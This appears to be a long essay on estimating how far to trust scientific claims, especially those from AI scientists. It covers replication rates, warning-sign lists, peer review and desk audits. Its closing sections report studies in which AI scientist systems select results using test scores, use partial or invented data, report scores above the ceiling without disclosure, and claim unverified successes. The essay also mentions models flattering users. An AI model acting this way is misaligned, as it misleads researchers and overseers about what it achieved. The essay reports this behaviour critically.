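Finally, the formula treats every hypothesis as either true or false. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* examines this assumption. Real effects vary in size, and many are small but not zero. Stating a size in the claim helps, because "this drug shortens the illness by at least a day" is often more clearly true or false than "this drug has an effect."

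### How often findings replicate

Nobody can observe *R* directly, but researchers have repeated many published studies and counted how often the result held up. The New York Times (2026) describes two such projects led by the psychologist Brian Nosek, one in psychology and one in cancer biology. The newest large programme is SCORE, funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. In April 2026, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reported SCORE's main replication results, which cover 164 papers from 54 journals. For genetics, *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) cites a survey of reported links between gene variants and common diseases.

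| What researchers repeated | How much held up |
|---|---|
| 100 psychology papers | 39% |
| 50 cancer-biology experiments on animals and human cells | Fewer than half |
| 164 social and behavioural science papers from 2009 to 2018 | 49% |
| 166 gene–disease links, each studied at least three times | 6 links (about 4%) replicated consistently |

In its 2015 report on the psychology project, the Open Science Collaboration found that more surprising effects replicated less often. The relationship was modest, but Bayes' rule predicts it. Surprising hypotheses start with a lower probability, so a larger share of the positive results about them are false.

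These percentages don't measure the share of findings that are true. Tyner and colleagues stress that a replication can miss a real effect, and that an original study and its replication can both be wrong because they share a faulty measure. The rate also depends on how success is defined, and SCORE's ranged from 29% to 75% across 13 criteria. Low power probably doesn't explain most of the failures, because the typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one. But the median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

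Every study in the SCORE sample already had a positive result, so a replication rate of 49% is too high a starting probability for a hypothesis that nobody has tested. If half of the published successes were true, and each came from a test with a likelihood ratio of 16, then only about 6% of the hypotheses tested were true, or about 15% with 10% bias. Starting from the replication rate and then multiplying by the original study's likelihood ratio would count that study twice.

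### Choosing the comparison class

Every claim belongs to many groups of similar claims, and the starting probability can vary widely depending on which group is used. If an AI scientist reports that a gene variant causes a disease, a reader could compare the claim with all published findings in medicine, with findings about gene variants, or with that system's earlier reports.

The starting probability usually depends more on how the claim arose than on its subject. If the system picked a genetic variant out of 500 candidates, and geneticists expected about five of them to have a real effect, the starting probability is 1%. If a laboratory already suspected the variant for good biological reasons and asked the system to test it, the starting probability might be 30%, even though the two reports could look identical.

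The comparison also has to fit the question. In mathematics, people easily confuse the chance that an AI system will solve a problem with the chance that an announced solution is correct. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems for the October release and published results on 372, or about 9%. OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems the same 68 open Erdős problems, chosen for interest and difficulty, with a budget of $300 per problem. The best system, GPT-6 Astra, solved 3%, and the other four solved none.

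These rates differ because the problems, budgets and models differ. They can help someone decide whether to pay for an attempt, but someone judging a finished proof needs to know how often earlier finished proofs were correct. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three of its proofs and repaired 14 others, out of 722 manuscripts. That rate is low, but the count was made after four days and includes only errors found by then. Unfiltered output is less reliable. In the screening of 700 Erdős problems, fewer than a third of the candidates that graders checked were correct. A published proof should therefore start with a higher probability than an unfiltered candidate.

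Adamczewski and Bloom call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator" when nobody discloses how many problems the AI system attempted. They take this point from a 2026 lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao, who observed that companies announce their successes but not their failures. If the number of attempts is missing, a reader should look for a test like Adamczewski and Bloom's, which fixed the problems in advance and reported all the results.

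It is best to write down the comparison class before looking closely at the evidence, because afterwards it is tempting to choose whichever class gives the preferred answer. Using two or three reasonable classes gives a range of starting probabilities. If both ends lead to the same decision, there is no need to argue about which class is correct.

### Mathematics in 2026

A well-chosen comparison class can also go out of date. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* collected notable conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated their status in 2020. Their time to resolution fit a half-life of about 100 years, although AI Impacts warns that various biases probably distort this. At that rate, about one problem from a list of 100 open problems should be resolved every 17 months.

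In December 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. The half-life would have predicted about a third of one problem. The half-life comes from a different list of problems, so the comparison is rough, but no reasonable adjustment would close a roughly ninetyfold gap.

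The old rate fairly described how quickly people had been solving such problems, but it became misleading when AI systems started working on them too. Anyone still using it in November would have given a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis far too low a starting probability. The Lean proof was strong enough evidence to overcome that, but a correct proof in ordinary prose, which takes months to read, might have been left until last.

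A newer generalisation, that language models' mathematical successes are mostly counterexamples, lasted only a few months. In August, Gowers (2026) observed in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that the most famous problems solved by language models, including the Jacobian conjecture and Erdős's unit distance conjecture, had almost all fallen to counterexamples. He expected his account to date quickly, and he did not conclude that AI counterexamples deserve more trust than AI proofs of general statements, though a reader could have. In OpenAI's October release, only 78 of the 372 results (21%) were counterexamples. djbinder found a similar share across the 300 most-discussed problems, where counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

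The exact shares depend on what counts as a counterexample. Gowers's example is Vinogradov's theorem, that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes. With some logical rearranging, one can describe its proof as finding a counterexample, though no mathematician would. Still, the data give little reason to think that AI is mainly good at counterexamples.

The count of 32 can also mislead if applied too widely. It covers the most-discussed problems, which presumably attract the most effort and computing power. The 3% on Adamczewski and Bloom's list is probably a better guide to what a modest budget achieves on a hard, little-known problem.

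### Why the record does not carry over to biology

The success in mathematics depends heavily on a kind of checking that biology doesn't have, so it may not justify a higher starting probability for an AI scientist's claim about a protein.

Suppose a system tries to establish 4,000 false statements. If they are mathematical and a program checks each proof, essentially none will pass. If they are biological and the system tests each at the usual 5% threshold, about 200 will pass. More attempts therefore produce more false findings in biology, while in mathematics they mostly add chances to find a correct proof. Mathematics has less of an advantage when nobody has formalised the proof, and only 42% of OpenAI's October results came with a complete Lean proof.

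Biology also depends on facts that reasoning cannot supply. More computing can be enough to find a proof, because the proof follows from axioms the system already has. But if nobody has measured how a cell responds to a drug, the system has to wait for an experiment, and the result will be noisy.

Mistakes also tend to have different consequences in mathematics and biology. Gwern notes in *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* that when a proof turns out to be flawed, the theorem is usually still true, as happened with the generalized quantum Stein's lemma. Mathematicians often have other reasons to believe a theorem before anyone proves it. A biological finding from a contaminated sample usually has no such support. A flawed disproof of something mathematicians had good reason to believe usually has none either, so Gwern's observation lends little support to an AI scientist's result that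 contradicts a consensus.

The starting probability for a claim in biology should therefore come from biology's own record. That record includes the 6 out of 166 gene–disease links and the 450 enzyme predictions, most of which were already known or implausible. AI scientists may build a better record in biology, but people will have to count it separately.

### Whether a starting probability is only prejudice

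Some critics think that this procedure assumes what it should prove. Wren (2005), in *Truth, Probability, and Frameworks*, argued that Ioannidis did this by relying on the probability that a finding was true before the study, which nobody knows. He added that if most findings are false, then so are most of the studies Ioannidis cited. Another worry is that specialists who call a claim improbable may just be defending their own work. Ioannidis himself warned that prestigious researchers can use peer review to suppress findings that refute theirs.

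A reader who refuses to name a starting probability still assumes one. For example, many people take a 5% false-positive rate to mean that a positive finding is 95% likely to be true. With 80% power, that is correct only if the claim had about a 54% chance of being true before the test, which is generous for a claim that contradicts what most specialists believe. Stating the number at least lets others ask where it came from, and a count of how many similar claims held up is a better basis for it than intuition.

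Good evidence also makes the starting point less important. Suppose a sceptic starts at 1% and an enthusiast at 20%. After one positive result with a likelihood ratio of 16, they are at 14% and 80%, still far apart. After three independent results of that strength, they are at 98% and 99.9%. Someone who starts at exactly zero will stay there whatever the evidence, which is a good reason to start above zero.

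It often helps to work backwards from the decision. The hospital that would change a treatment only above 90% probability needs a starting probability of at least about 0.2% for three independent positive results to be enough. Its doctors don't need to agree on a starting probability as long as they all put it above 0.2%.

The objection is harder to answer when prejudice affects the likelihood ratio. A sceptic can accept a fair starting probability but still insist that every positive result from an AI scientist probably comes from some hidden flaw, which in Ioannidis's terms means choosing a large *u*. If *u* is 0.5 and the same flaw could affect every test, no number of positive results can more than double the odds.

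But *u* can be measured to some extent. Testers can give the system data that they know contains nothing to find, and count how often it reports a success. Nihar Shah's group did something close to this with its noisy dataset, and The AI Scientist failed. Anyone who assumes a high *u* for a system that passes many such tests, or a low one for a system that fails them, should have to explain why.

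## Judging by surface traits

After setting a starting probability, a reader would ideally examine the evidence, but readers never do this for most claims. Reading a difficult proof or re-running an analysis can take days, so people first decide which claims deserve the effort, usually by surface traits. Such a trait has a likelihood ratio like any other evidence. Several experienced readers have written down the traits they rely on, so it is possible to ask which ones still work when a machine wrote the claim.

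### Four lists of warning signs

The best-known list of warning signs is humorous but has a serious use. Baez's *The Crackpot Index* starts every revolutionary theory of physics at −5 points and adds points for each warning sign. It adds 1 point for every statement that nearly everyone agrees is false, 5 for each word in capital letters, 10 if the author asks for secrecy for fear of theft, and 40 if the author invokes Galileo. The largest basic penalty, 50 points, is for a theory that makes no concrete testable predictions.

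John Baez, a mathematical physicist, learned the signs of crackpot physics while moderating an online physics forum, according to the introduction to *A Simple Method for Rating Potentially Revolutionary Contributions to Physics*, a reprint of his crackpot index. An earlier reprint, NZ Skeptics' *The Crackpot Index* (1993), remarks that many amateur theories were surprisingly similar in style. Most of the index's items concern how the author gets on with other physicists. Misspelling Einstein suggests that the author has read little physics, and complaining about a conspiracy suggests that the author has stopped listening to corrections.

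The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong* in 2008, after several people had asked him about a preprint that claimed to solve a famous problem about comparing networks. His list is meant to help someone decide in ten minutes or less whether such a paper is worth reading. Aaronson deliberately left out the authors' identity because he saw a danger of elitism. The right-hand column gives the quality each sign seems to stand in for.

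| Aaronson's sign | What it is a proxy for |
|---|---|
| The authors don't use TeX, the standard typesetting software | Having worked among mathematicians |
| They misunderstand the question | Basic knowledge of the field |
| The approach seems to prove something much stronger, and perhaps false | Having tested their own argument |
| It conflicts with a known impossibility result | Knowing what others have ruled out |
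| The wording weakens towards the end | Having a proof at all |
| Technicalities start without a new idea | A reason why nobody found this earlier |
| The paper builds on no previous work | Having learned from earlier attempts |
| It spends pages on standard material | Knowing what specialists know |
| It dwells on practical or philosophical consequences | Knowing what specialists already care about |
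| The techniques seem too weak for the problem | A sense of how hard the problem is |

Only the TeX sign is purely about appearance. Aaronson said it catches at least 60% of wrong breakthroughs, presumably without a careful count, and named two scientists who had written breakthrough papers without TeX. He called the last sign the hardest to apply but often the decisive one. Readers immediately disagreed about it. One commenter thought it also fit a celebrated and correct paper that gave a fast test for prime numbers, but Aaronson had seen a big new idea in that paper. So the most useful signs on the list depend heavily on who is reading.

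Irving Langmuir, who won the 1932 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, was interested in honest professionals who fool themselves. *Pathological Science* (Langmuir, 1968), the transcript of a talk he gave in 1953, describes his visit to the laboratory of two physicists at Columbia University, Davis and Barnes. They had reported that electrons attached themselves to alpha particles only at certain voltages, exact to a hundredth of a volt. Barnes measured this by counting faint flashes on a screen in a dark room. Langmuir asked the assistant to change the voltage without telling Barnes, and from then on the counts were unrelated to the voltage.

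Langmuir listed six symptoms that this case shared with others. A barely detectable cause produces the effect, and a stronger cause doesn't produce a stronger effect. The effect stays close to the limit of detection. The researchers claim great accuracy, propose fantastic theories, and answer each criticism with an excuse invented on the spot. Supporters come to make up about half of those involved, then gradually disappear.

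Langmuir's first symptom, an effect that doesn't depend on its supposed cause, carries over well to AI scientists. In the wetlands study, scrambled embeddings changed the result about as much as real ones. But a claim can have the symptoms and still pass a good test. Fred Allison believed he could detect tiny traces of chemicals by a magnetic effect on light, and his work fit Langmuir's description. Yet when colleagues gave him 20 or 30 secretly labelled solutions, he identified all of them correctly. The chemist Wendell Latimer used Allison's method to report a rare form of hydrogen, but afterwards he could never repeat the experiment. Langmuir had no explanation for this.

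The newest list, *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* (2025), by the pseudonymous eggsyntax, is for people who believe a chatbot has helped them make a breakthrough. It describes a typical case in which a language model has confirmed the idea's importance in a long conversation, the person has published no peer-reviewed research in the area, and the text contains new terminology and words such as "recursive", "fractal" or "quantum". The long conversation matters because models tend to agree with their users. The vocabulary often accompanies ideas too vague to test.

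eggsyntax recommends showing the idea to a different model from a fresh account, without revealing whose it is, and deciding beforehand how much weight the answer will get. The next step is to state a quantitative hypothesis, register the prediction publicly and run the experiment. In the comments, Charlie Steiner objected that plenty of good science starts without a hypothesis, and suggested asking whether the person really knows the state of the art. eggsyntax agreed with much of this but worried that people who had been fooled would use any exception as an excuse. The post also warns against the opposite mistake of dismissing an idea merely because a language model was involved.

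### Why the lists used to work

Suppose an expert receives 200 manuscripts, two of which are correct, and needs three days to read one properly. Reading all of them would take 600 days. If the expert first spends ten minutes on each, checking only surface traits, and this screening removes 90% of the wrong manuscripts and 20% of the correct ones, then on average about 20 wrong manuscripts and 1.6 correct ones remain. The screening takes 33 hours and reading the rest takes 64 days, and the share of correct manuscripts rises from 1% to about 7%. Sometimes losing a correct manuscript is a real drawback, but without screening the expert would realistically read almost nothing.

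Judging work by surface traits was effective because people learned competence and polish through the same training. Somebody who had spent ten years learning to prove theorems had also learned to typeset them, cite earlier work and leave out what every reader knew. People without the training had to imitate each of these habits separately, and few bothered.

A language model makes these surface traits very easy to imitate. If 80% of manuscripts now pass the quick look, whether correct or wrong, 160 remain. Only 1% of those are correct, and reading all 160 takes 480 days.

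An AI scientist would also do very well on most of Baez's index. It doesn't misspell Einstein, write in capitals or complain about a conspiracy. It can still fail the items about content, such as false or inconsistent statements, undefined terms and missing predictions, but a reader needs some physics to apply most of those.

### What polished prose signals now

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how the link between style and quality changed. They gathered 2.1 million preprints posted to three large repositories from January 2018 to June 2024, and estimated from the words in each abstract whether a language model had helped to write it. They measured the complexity of the writing by sentence length and syllables per word. Their stand-in for quality was whether a preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed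 journal or conference by June 2024.

Kusumegi and colleagues found that more complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI help, but a lower chance among papers with such signs. This reversal appeared in all three collections of papers, and promotional language showed the same pattern. The reversal also appeared in 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference, for which they used the scores in about 28,000 referee reports in place of publication. Authors also posted between 36% and 60% more papers after they started using language models, depending on the collection, so reviewers had more to read just as the common shortcut of judging papers by their writing was failing.

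The study doesn't show that AI help makes research worse. As Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge, the detection method almost certainly misses authors who heavily edit the model's text. The papers it flags may come more often from authors who took less care, and a very complex abstract may be one that nobody revised. Publication is also an imperfect measure of quality, especially for papers posted a few months before the cutoff. The data predate today's much better models, although it is hard to see why better machine writing would restore the old link between writing and quality.

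A reader also can't reject everything that sounds machine-written, because too much ordinary science now does. Liang, Manning and Zou (2025) estimated that language models had modified up to 22% of computer science papers and up to 9% of mathematics papers by September 2024. In AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question*, Mathijs de Vaan, one of the leaders of the Kusumegi study, put the figure at around 30% for one large preprint server by the end of that year. The estimates come from different methods, and both are out of date.

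Losing clumsy English as a warning sign has a good side, because it was always an unfair reason to dismiss a paper. *Bridging Language Barriers* (Dalaman, Kalay and Kettlewell, 2025) studied more than a million authors and found that the vocabulary ranges of native and non-native English speakers had converged.

When AI scientists write all the manuscripts, good and bad ones are about equally polished, so polish has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Bad prose is no longer much of a warning either. The first version of the October 2026 refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held belief about how long certain logic problems take to solve, was correct even though it was unreadable.

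### Ramanujan, Heegner and the circle-squarers

People who object to judging by surface traits often mention Srinivasa Ramanujan. In January 1913 he was a clerk in Madras without a degree, and he sent the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy nine pages of formulas with hardly any proofs. According to an account from IMSc, a mathematics institute in Chennai, Hardy at first decided the writer must be a fraud and went about his day. But he kept wondering whether a fraud of genius was more or less likely than an unknown mathematician of genius, and that evening he discussed the letter with his colleague J. E. Littlewood.

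Hardy's question compares two explanations for the same letter, much as a likelihood ratio does. He also checked what he could. He recognised one formula as a classical result. An expert on integrals, he proved two of Ramanujan's, with more trouble than he had expected. He could not work out several formulas of another kind at all, but concluded that they must be true because "no one would have had the imagination to invent them".

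Even so, Hardy did not accept the letter as it stood. IMSc recounts that his reply asked for proofs many times. Littlewood apparently suspected that Ramanujan was hiding his method for fear that others would use it, a fear that would have scored 10 points on Baez's index. In *S. Ramanujan to G.H. Hardy*, Ramanujan replied that he was "a little pained" by the suggestion, and attempted a demonstration. Hardy later discussed 15 representative formulas from the letters, of which one was false and another misleading. He estimated that about two-thirds of Ramanujan's best work in India was rediscovery.

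Hardy's argument that no one could have imagined Ramanujan's formulas unless they were true would be dangerous today, because a language model can invent strange formulas by the thousand. His other method, testing the part of the work he knew best, has become easier. Software can now check the formulas in Ramanujan's letter numerically, as Wolfram points out in *Who Was Ramanujan?*.

In 1952 Kurt Heegner published a solution to Carl Friedrich Gauss's problem of which number systems of a certain kind have unique factorisation into primes, as the whole numbers do. Patterson describes him in *The life of Kurt Heegner* as a private scholar who worked on electronics as well as mathematics and never held a university appointment. Mathematicians did not accept his proof. They re-examined it and found it sound only after Harold Stark and Alan Baker solved the problem in 1966, the year after Heegner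 died.

Heegner's proof had passed one of the usual tests by being published in a journal, but 14 years went by before anyone read it carefully enough to judge it. Ramanujan had much weaker credentials, yet his work reached a specialist who tested some of the formulas the same day.

These two cases can't show how often experts are wrong to ignore outsiders, because people remember Ramanujan and Heegner precisely for having been right. The circle-squarers, who tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass, are a useful contrast because they failed. *De la quadrature du cercle au siècle des Lumières* (Jacob, 2014) describes how Jean-Étienne Montucla's history of such attempts quickly became the standard reference, so the record of failure was easy to look up. In 1775 the French Royal Academy of Sciences decided to stop examining these attempts.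 The title of *The Banning of Circle Squaring by the French Royal Academy* (Jacob, 2005) raises the question of whether that decision was authoritarian.

In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences stopped reading proposed solutions to squaring the circle. Mathematics lost nothing, because the construction is impossible, as Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882, and every solution the Academy refused to read was therefore wrong. The Academy had no such proof in 1775. It judged claims by their topic, which amounts to setting the starting probability at practically zero for everyone who worked on the problem. That can be reasonable for a problem that people have tried to solve for two thousand years without success. A similar rule in 2026 against AI solutions to famous mathematical problems would have excluded the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

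### Publication in a journal

Publication can be a very poor sign that somebody competent has checked the work, though many readers rely on it. One example is the paper "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search", about the problem of deciding whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once (SAT). It appeared in 2025 in *Frontiers of Computer Science*, a Springer Nature journal, and its abstract claimed a result even stronger than P ≠ NP, perhaps the most famous open conjecture in computer science. P ≠ NP means that some problems whose solutions are quick to check are not quick to solve.

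The paper had impressive surface traits. One author was a deputy editor-in-chief of the journal, and an appendix collected praise from other researchers. Allender (2025) looked into both in *Some thoughts on journals, refereeing, and the P vs NP problem*. The specialists he knew on the editorial board told him they had not handled the paper or even known about it. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin, whose praise the authors had quoted, told him that he had not read the paper and that they had taken his words out of context.

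The main theorem concerns problems with conditions on *n* variables, each of which can take *d* values. Trying every combination takes about *dⁿ* steps. According to the theorem, no algorithm can do much better, even when each condition involves only two variables. For any constant *c* below 1, it would need more than *d* to the power *cn* steps. But more than 20 years earlier, Ryan Williams had published an algorithm that solves the two-variable case in about *d* to the power 0.8*n* steps. For 50 variables with ten values each, that is 10⁴⁰ steps instead of 10⁵⁰. The theorem is therefore false, and its proof cannot be repaired.

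*Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"* (Allender and Williams, 2025) also identifies the mistake in the argument. The proof assumes that every algorithm solves a problem by reducing it to slightly smaller ones in a particular way, which is true of only some algorithms. Xu and Zhou, who wrote the original paper, replied that Williams's algorithm needs an exponential amount of memory. Allender answered that the theorem has no condition on memory.

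The editor-in-chief declined to retract the paper because he had found no evidence of misconduct, but he agreed to publish the comment. So the absence of a retraction is also weak evidence that a paper's findings are correct, at least at a journal that retracts only for misconduct.

The argument proves too much and conflicts with a known result, which are two of Aaronson's signs. A specialist who remembered Williams's algorithm could have rejected the paper in minutes. Peer review still removes some bad papers, but a reader can't tell from the journal's name whether the right specialist saw this one. OpenAI released its October manuscripts without waiting for any journal, and withdrew very few of them in the first days.

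Journals also have to ration attention. Three computer science journals, one of which Allender used to edit, let an author submit only one paper in any 24 months on P versus NP or related long-standing questions. This rule is gentler than the Academy's, since every author gets at least one reading, but it relies on authors being few and slow. A thousand people with AI scientists could presumably each use up their allowance in an afternoon.

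### First impressions of scientists and language models

A specialist's first impression should be better than a list, because it draws on years of experience with the subject. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far. The researchers contacted scientists about 121,640 of their preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They had 26 language models propose hypotheses about the puzzle each preprint addressed, without showing the models the scientists' own hypotheses. Each scientist then rated five of the proposals for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to pursue them. 6,749 scientists took part, and 5,259 gave usable ratings.

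The scientists were more willing to pursue AI hypotheses that resembled their own. They rated these hypotheses as less novel but more feasible and more likely to be true. Of the three ratings, likelihood of being true was by far the most strongly linked to willingness. Highly cited scientists were less willing to pursue any of the AI hypotheses, even though they did not rate them as less novel, feasible or likely to be true, so their reluctance must have had another cause.

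The preference for familiar ideas may not be a bias. The authors had presumably found some support for their own hypotheses, so a similar one may be more likely to be true. The survey can't settle this, because nobody tested the hypotheses. But a finding that contradicts the consensus will rarely resemble what specialists already work on, so they will tend to judge it poorly at first, whether or not it is right. How interesting an idea seems is also hard to connect to its likely impact. In *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs* (2024), research group leaders rated AI-generated ideas 2.4 out of 5 for interest on average, and ideas built from concepts with high predicted citations scored no higher than ideas built from random concepts.

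Language models have the opposite weakness and rate nearly everything favorably. Bao and colleagues asked several models to rate the same hypotheses, and no model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any dimension. Most of the models' scores fell in the upper middle of the scale. The models also rated AI-generated hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, gave them average scores of 6.67 and 4.36, respectively, on a nine-point scale. Newer models may be stricter, but fabricated papers have fooled AI reviewers too. Someone who follows eggsyntax's advice and consults a fresh model should therefore take a negative answer more seriously than a positive one.

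Judgments of finished studies can be tested better, because a replication eventually shows who guessed right. *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully* (Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers, 2020) gave 233 people without a doctorate in psychology short descriptions of 27 well-known findings. Their predictions of whether a finding would replicate were correct 59% of the time with the description alone, and 67% of the time when they were also told how strong the original evidence was. In *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research* (Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2015), psychologists bet on 41 replications. The final market prices pointed to the correct outcome 71% of the time, but these participants could read the original papers.

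If people are equally good at recognising findings that will replicate and findings that won't, an accuracy of 59% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 0.59 / 0.41, or about 1.4. The ratio is about 2.4 for the betting market and was 16 for the single planned experiment in the earlier example. A favourable first impression should therefore raise a claim's probability from 1% to about 1.4%, or to 2.4% if a whole market agrees. These figures also come from papers by human psychologists, who usually write less persuasively about an invented dataset than about a real one.

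### Traits that still carry information

A trait remains useful if a false claim can't acquire it cheaply. The table applies this test to manuscripts from AI scientists.

| Trait | How much it still tells a reader |
|---|---|
| Polished text, correct format, long reference list | Almost nothing |
| Strange or clumsy text | Very little |
| Author's credentials or institution | Something, if that person has checked the work and will answer for it |
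| Publication in a journal | Something, but less for a claim outside its reviewers' expertise |
| Praise from a named expert | Nothing until the expert confirms having read it |
| Abstract claims more than the results support | A good reason for doubt |
| Concrete prediction that others can check | A lot, especially once somebody has checked it |
| Specific answer to the strongest objection | A lot, if the answer holds up |

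Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors who can no longer rely on style will fall back on pedigree and affiliation, which would hurt outsiders like Heegner. Editors could resist this by removing surface traits before they judge a paper. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), a survey of how scientists rate research ideas, presented every idea in the same template, with fields such as the problem, the solution and the key insight. This kept raters from telling human and AI ideas apart by their style. An editor could ask every author for the same kind of summary, and read the full manuscript only if the summary looked promising.

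A checkable prediction is useful because it makes a false claim easy to expose. In mathematics, the equivalent is a consequence that a computer can test, such as the numerical value of a formula. One of Aaronson's commenters suggested waiting a week or two after a well-publicised claim, since errors that survive that long are at least more interesting. OpenAI's sign error was found within a day. But waiting helps only if people are examining the claim, and hardly anybody was examining Heegner's.

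The strongest objection is usually quite specific. For the SAT paper, it was that Williams had already solved one case faster than the theorem allowed. For the 450 enzyme predictions, it was that *E. coli* dies without *TsaC* even when it has plenty of *yciO*. An author who raises such an objection without being asked probably knows the field and has tried to disprove the claim.

A language model can write a fluent reply to any objection, so an AI scientist could easily show Langmuir's fifth symptom, answering criticism with excuses made up on the spot. Readers should check that the reply points to something definite, such as the step where the proof stops applying to the case Williams solved, or a control experiment and its result. If the reply only explains at greater length why the critic has misunderstood the work, it hasn't answered the objection.

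## Checking the code, data and logs behind the result

If a claim still looks worth the effort, the next step is a desk audit, which checks the result using only its existing records, without new data or a new analysis. The auditor obtains the files, reruns the code, traces each headline number to an output, compares the described method with the code, counts the discarded attempts and checks the citations. The AI reviewer of the wetlands study did part of this in 73 minutes. A person would probably need a day or two.

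### Obtaining the files

The auditor needs the code, the data and the run log, which records what the AI scientist tried, in what order, and with which data and tools. A useful log includes the instructions the model received, the exact model version, every command with its output, and the seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices).

AI scientists work through software, so keeping such a log takes very little effort, but most developers don't release one. In their August 2026 survey, Ding and colleagues examined what the developers of 24 runnable systems had made public. They turned the results into a checklist for reviewers and added three items they had not measured.

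| What the developer should disclose | Minimum evidence | Systems that did so |
|---|---|---|
| Where people stepped in | A list of those points | 88% |
| Code | A repository that runs | 83% |
| How the reported result was selected | Number of attempts and the selection rule | 67% |
| Seeds or logs | Enough to run the work again | 38% |
| How novelty was checked | The method, plus an independent check of a sample | 38% |
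| The baseline the result beats | Its source and how much tuning it got | Not measured |
| Who accepted the result | A reviewer other than the system that produced it | Not measured |
| Hypotheses | A dated registration before the experiment | Not measured |

Under the checklist, a repository counts only if it contains the scripts, data and software environment needed to rerun the claimed result. A log must allow someone to reconstruct the run, so a screenshot or selected excerpt is not enough.

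One person classified the systems from the full papers to produce these percentages. A second person repeated this for ten systems, using only abstracts, and agreed on 90% of the entries about released files but only 60% of those about novelty checks and selection. The gap between code and logs is therefore more reliable than the 38% for novelty. Ding and colleagues also did not test whether the released code runs, so the share of systems whose code other people could use may be well below 83%.

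If nobody outside can see the files behind a result, readers have no reason to assume fewer bugs than usual. A missing log doesn't show that the result is wrong, because a company may, for example, have commercial reasons to keep its prompts secret. Even then, it could let an outsider inspect them in confidence.

### Rerunning the code and tracing the numbers

The auditor should rerun the code on a clean machine, because an agent may have left behind files that its script silently depends on. Ding and colleagues cite an attempt to reproduce 18 published studies about language models. None of the studies with executable code could be fully reproduced. They also cite an experiment in which a research agent reported success on all eight of its tasks, although none of the successes had been verified.

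A result that involves random choices is worth rerunning with several seeds. If the published score is better than nearly all the scores from those runs, it was probably the best of several attempts.

A successful rerun shows that the code and data produce the reported numbers, but it also reproduces any mistake in the code. The auditor therefore traces each number in the abstract back through the tables and output files to the script that computed it and the data that script read.

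In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) gave an AI scientist a dataset in which they had deliberately mislabelled 30% of the test examples, so even a program that knew the underlying rule perfectly would score only 70%. In one run, the AI scientist reported 71%. Its code used only part of the dataset, which its paper didn't mention. Rerunning that code would presumably have given 71% again, and only someone who checked which data it read would have found the problem.

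### Four tests of two AI scientists

The run was one of many in which Luo and colleagues tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and version 2 of The AI Scientist, for four faults. The noisy dataset that Undark described comes from the same study. Luo and colleagues invented a task so that the systems could not remember the answers from their training data. Each example was a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determined whether to accept or reject it. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place.

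To test how the systems chose benchmarks (standard datasets for comparing methods), they offered each system 20 datasets of increasing difficulty and told it to pick four. The names were random letters and the order changed each time, but the systems could see the best earlier score on each, which was higher for the easy ones.

The leakage test used the mislabelled data. A system that trained on the test examples could score above the ceiling, so a suspiciously high score would be a reason to check the code.

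To test for metric misuse, Luo and colleagues defined two equally sensible measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to rows with many different shapes and the other to rows with many colours. They then mislabelled test examples so that the systems would score worse on one measure, and checked whether the systems reported only the better score.

The last test checked whether the system used test scores to choose among finished experiments. Machine-learning researchers normally develop a method on training and validation data, and use the test data once, at the end. Luo and colleagues took five finished experiments from each of 20 projects and had the system's own selection mechanism pick the best. Then they reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test result, and ran the mechanism again. A mechanism that ignored test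 scores would have made the same choices.

| Test | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark choice | Took the first four datasets on the list in 82% of the runs where it chose any | Made 47% of its choices from the easiest group, compared with 18% when it could not see earlier scores |
| Leakage | Did not train on test data, but used partial or invented data in 2 of 20 runs | Did not train on test data, but used partial or invented data in 5 of 20 runs |
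| Metric misuse | No preference for the flattering measure; the choice depended on which was listed first | No preference for the flattering measure, but reported neither one in 16 of 40 runs |
| Selection after the fact | Picked the experiment with the best training and validation results 78.5% of the time, and 43.5% after the reversal | Picked it 82% of the time, and 31.5% after the reversal |

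The selection result is the most worrying. The AI Scientist picked the experiment with the worst training and validation results 49% of the time after the reversal, and never before it. Its papers would therefore tend to report test scores that are too high, for the same reason that the best of 20 analyses is weak evidence. The other faults look more like carelessness than an attempt to make the results look better. Taking the first four datasets on a list is a poor way to choose datasets, but it doesn't favour easy ones if the list is in random order.

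The invented data inflated some scores. The AI Scientist reported results above the ceiling in five of 20 runs, including three scores of 100%, and did not always disclose in its papers where the data came from.

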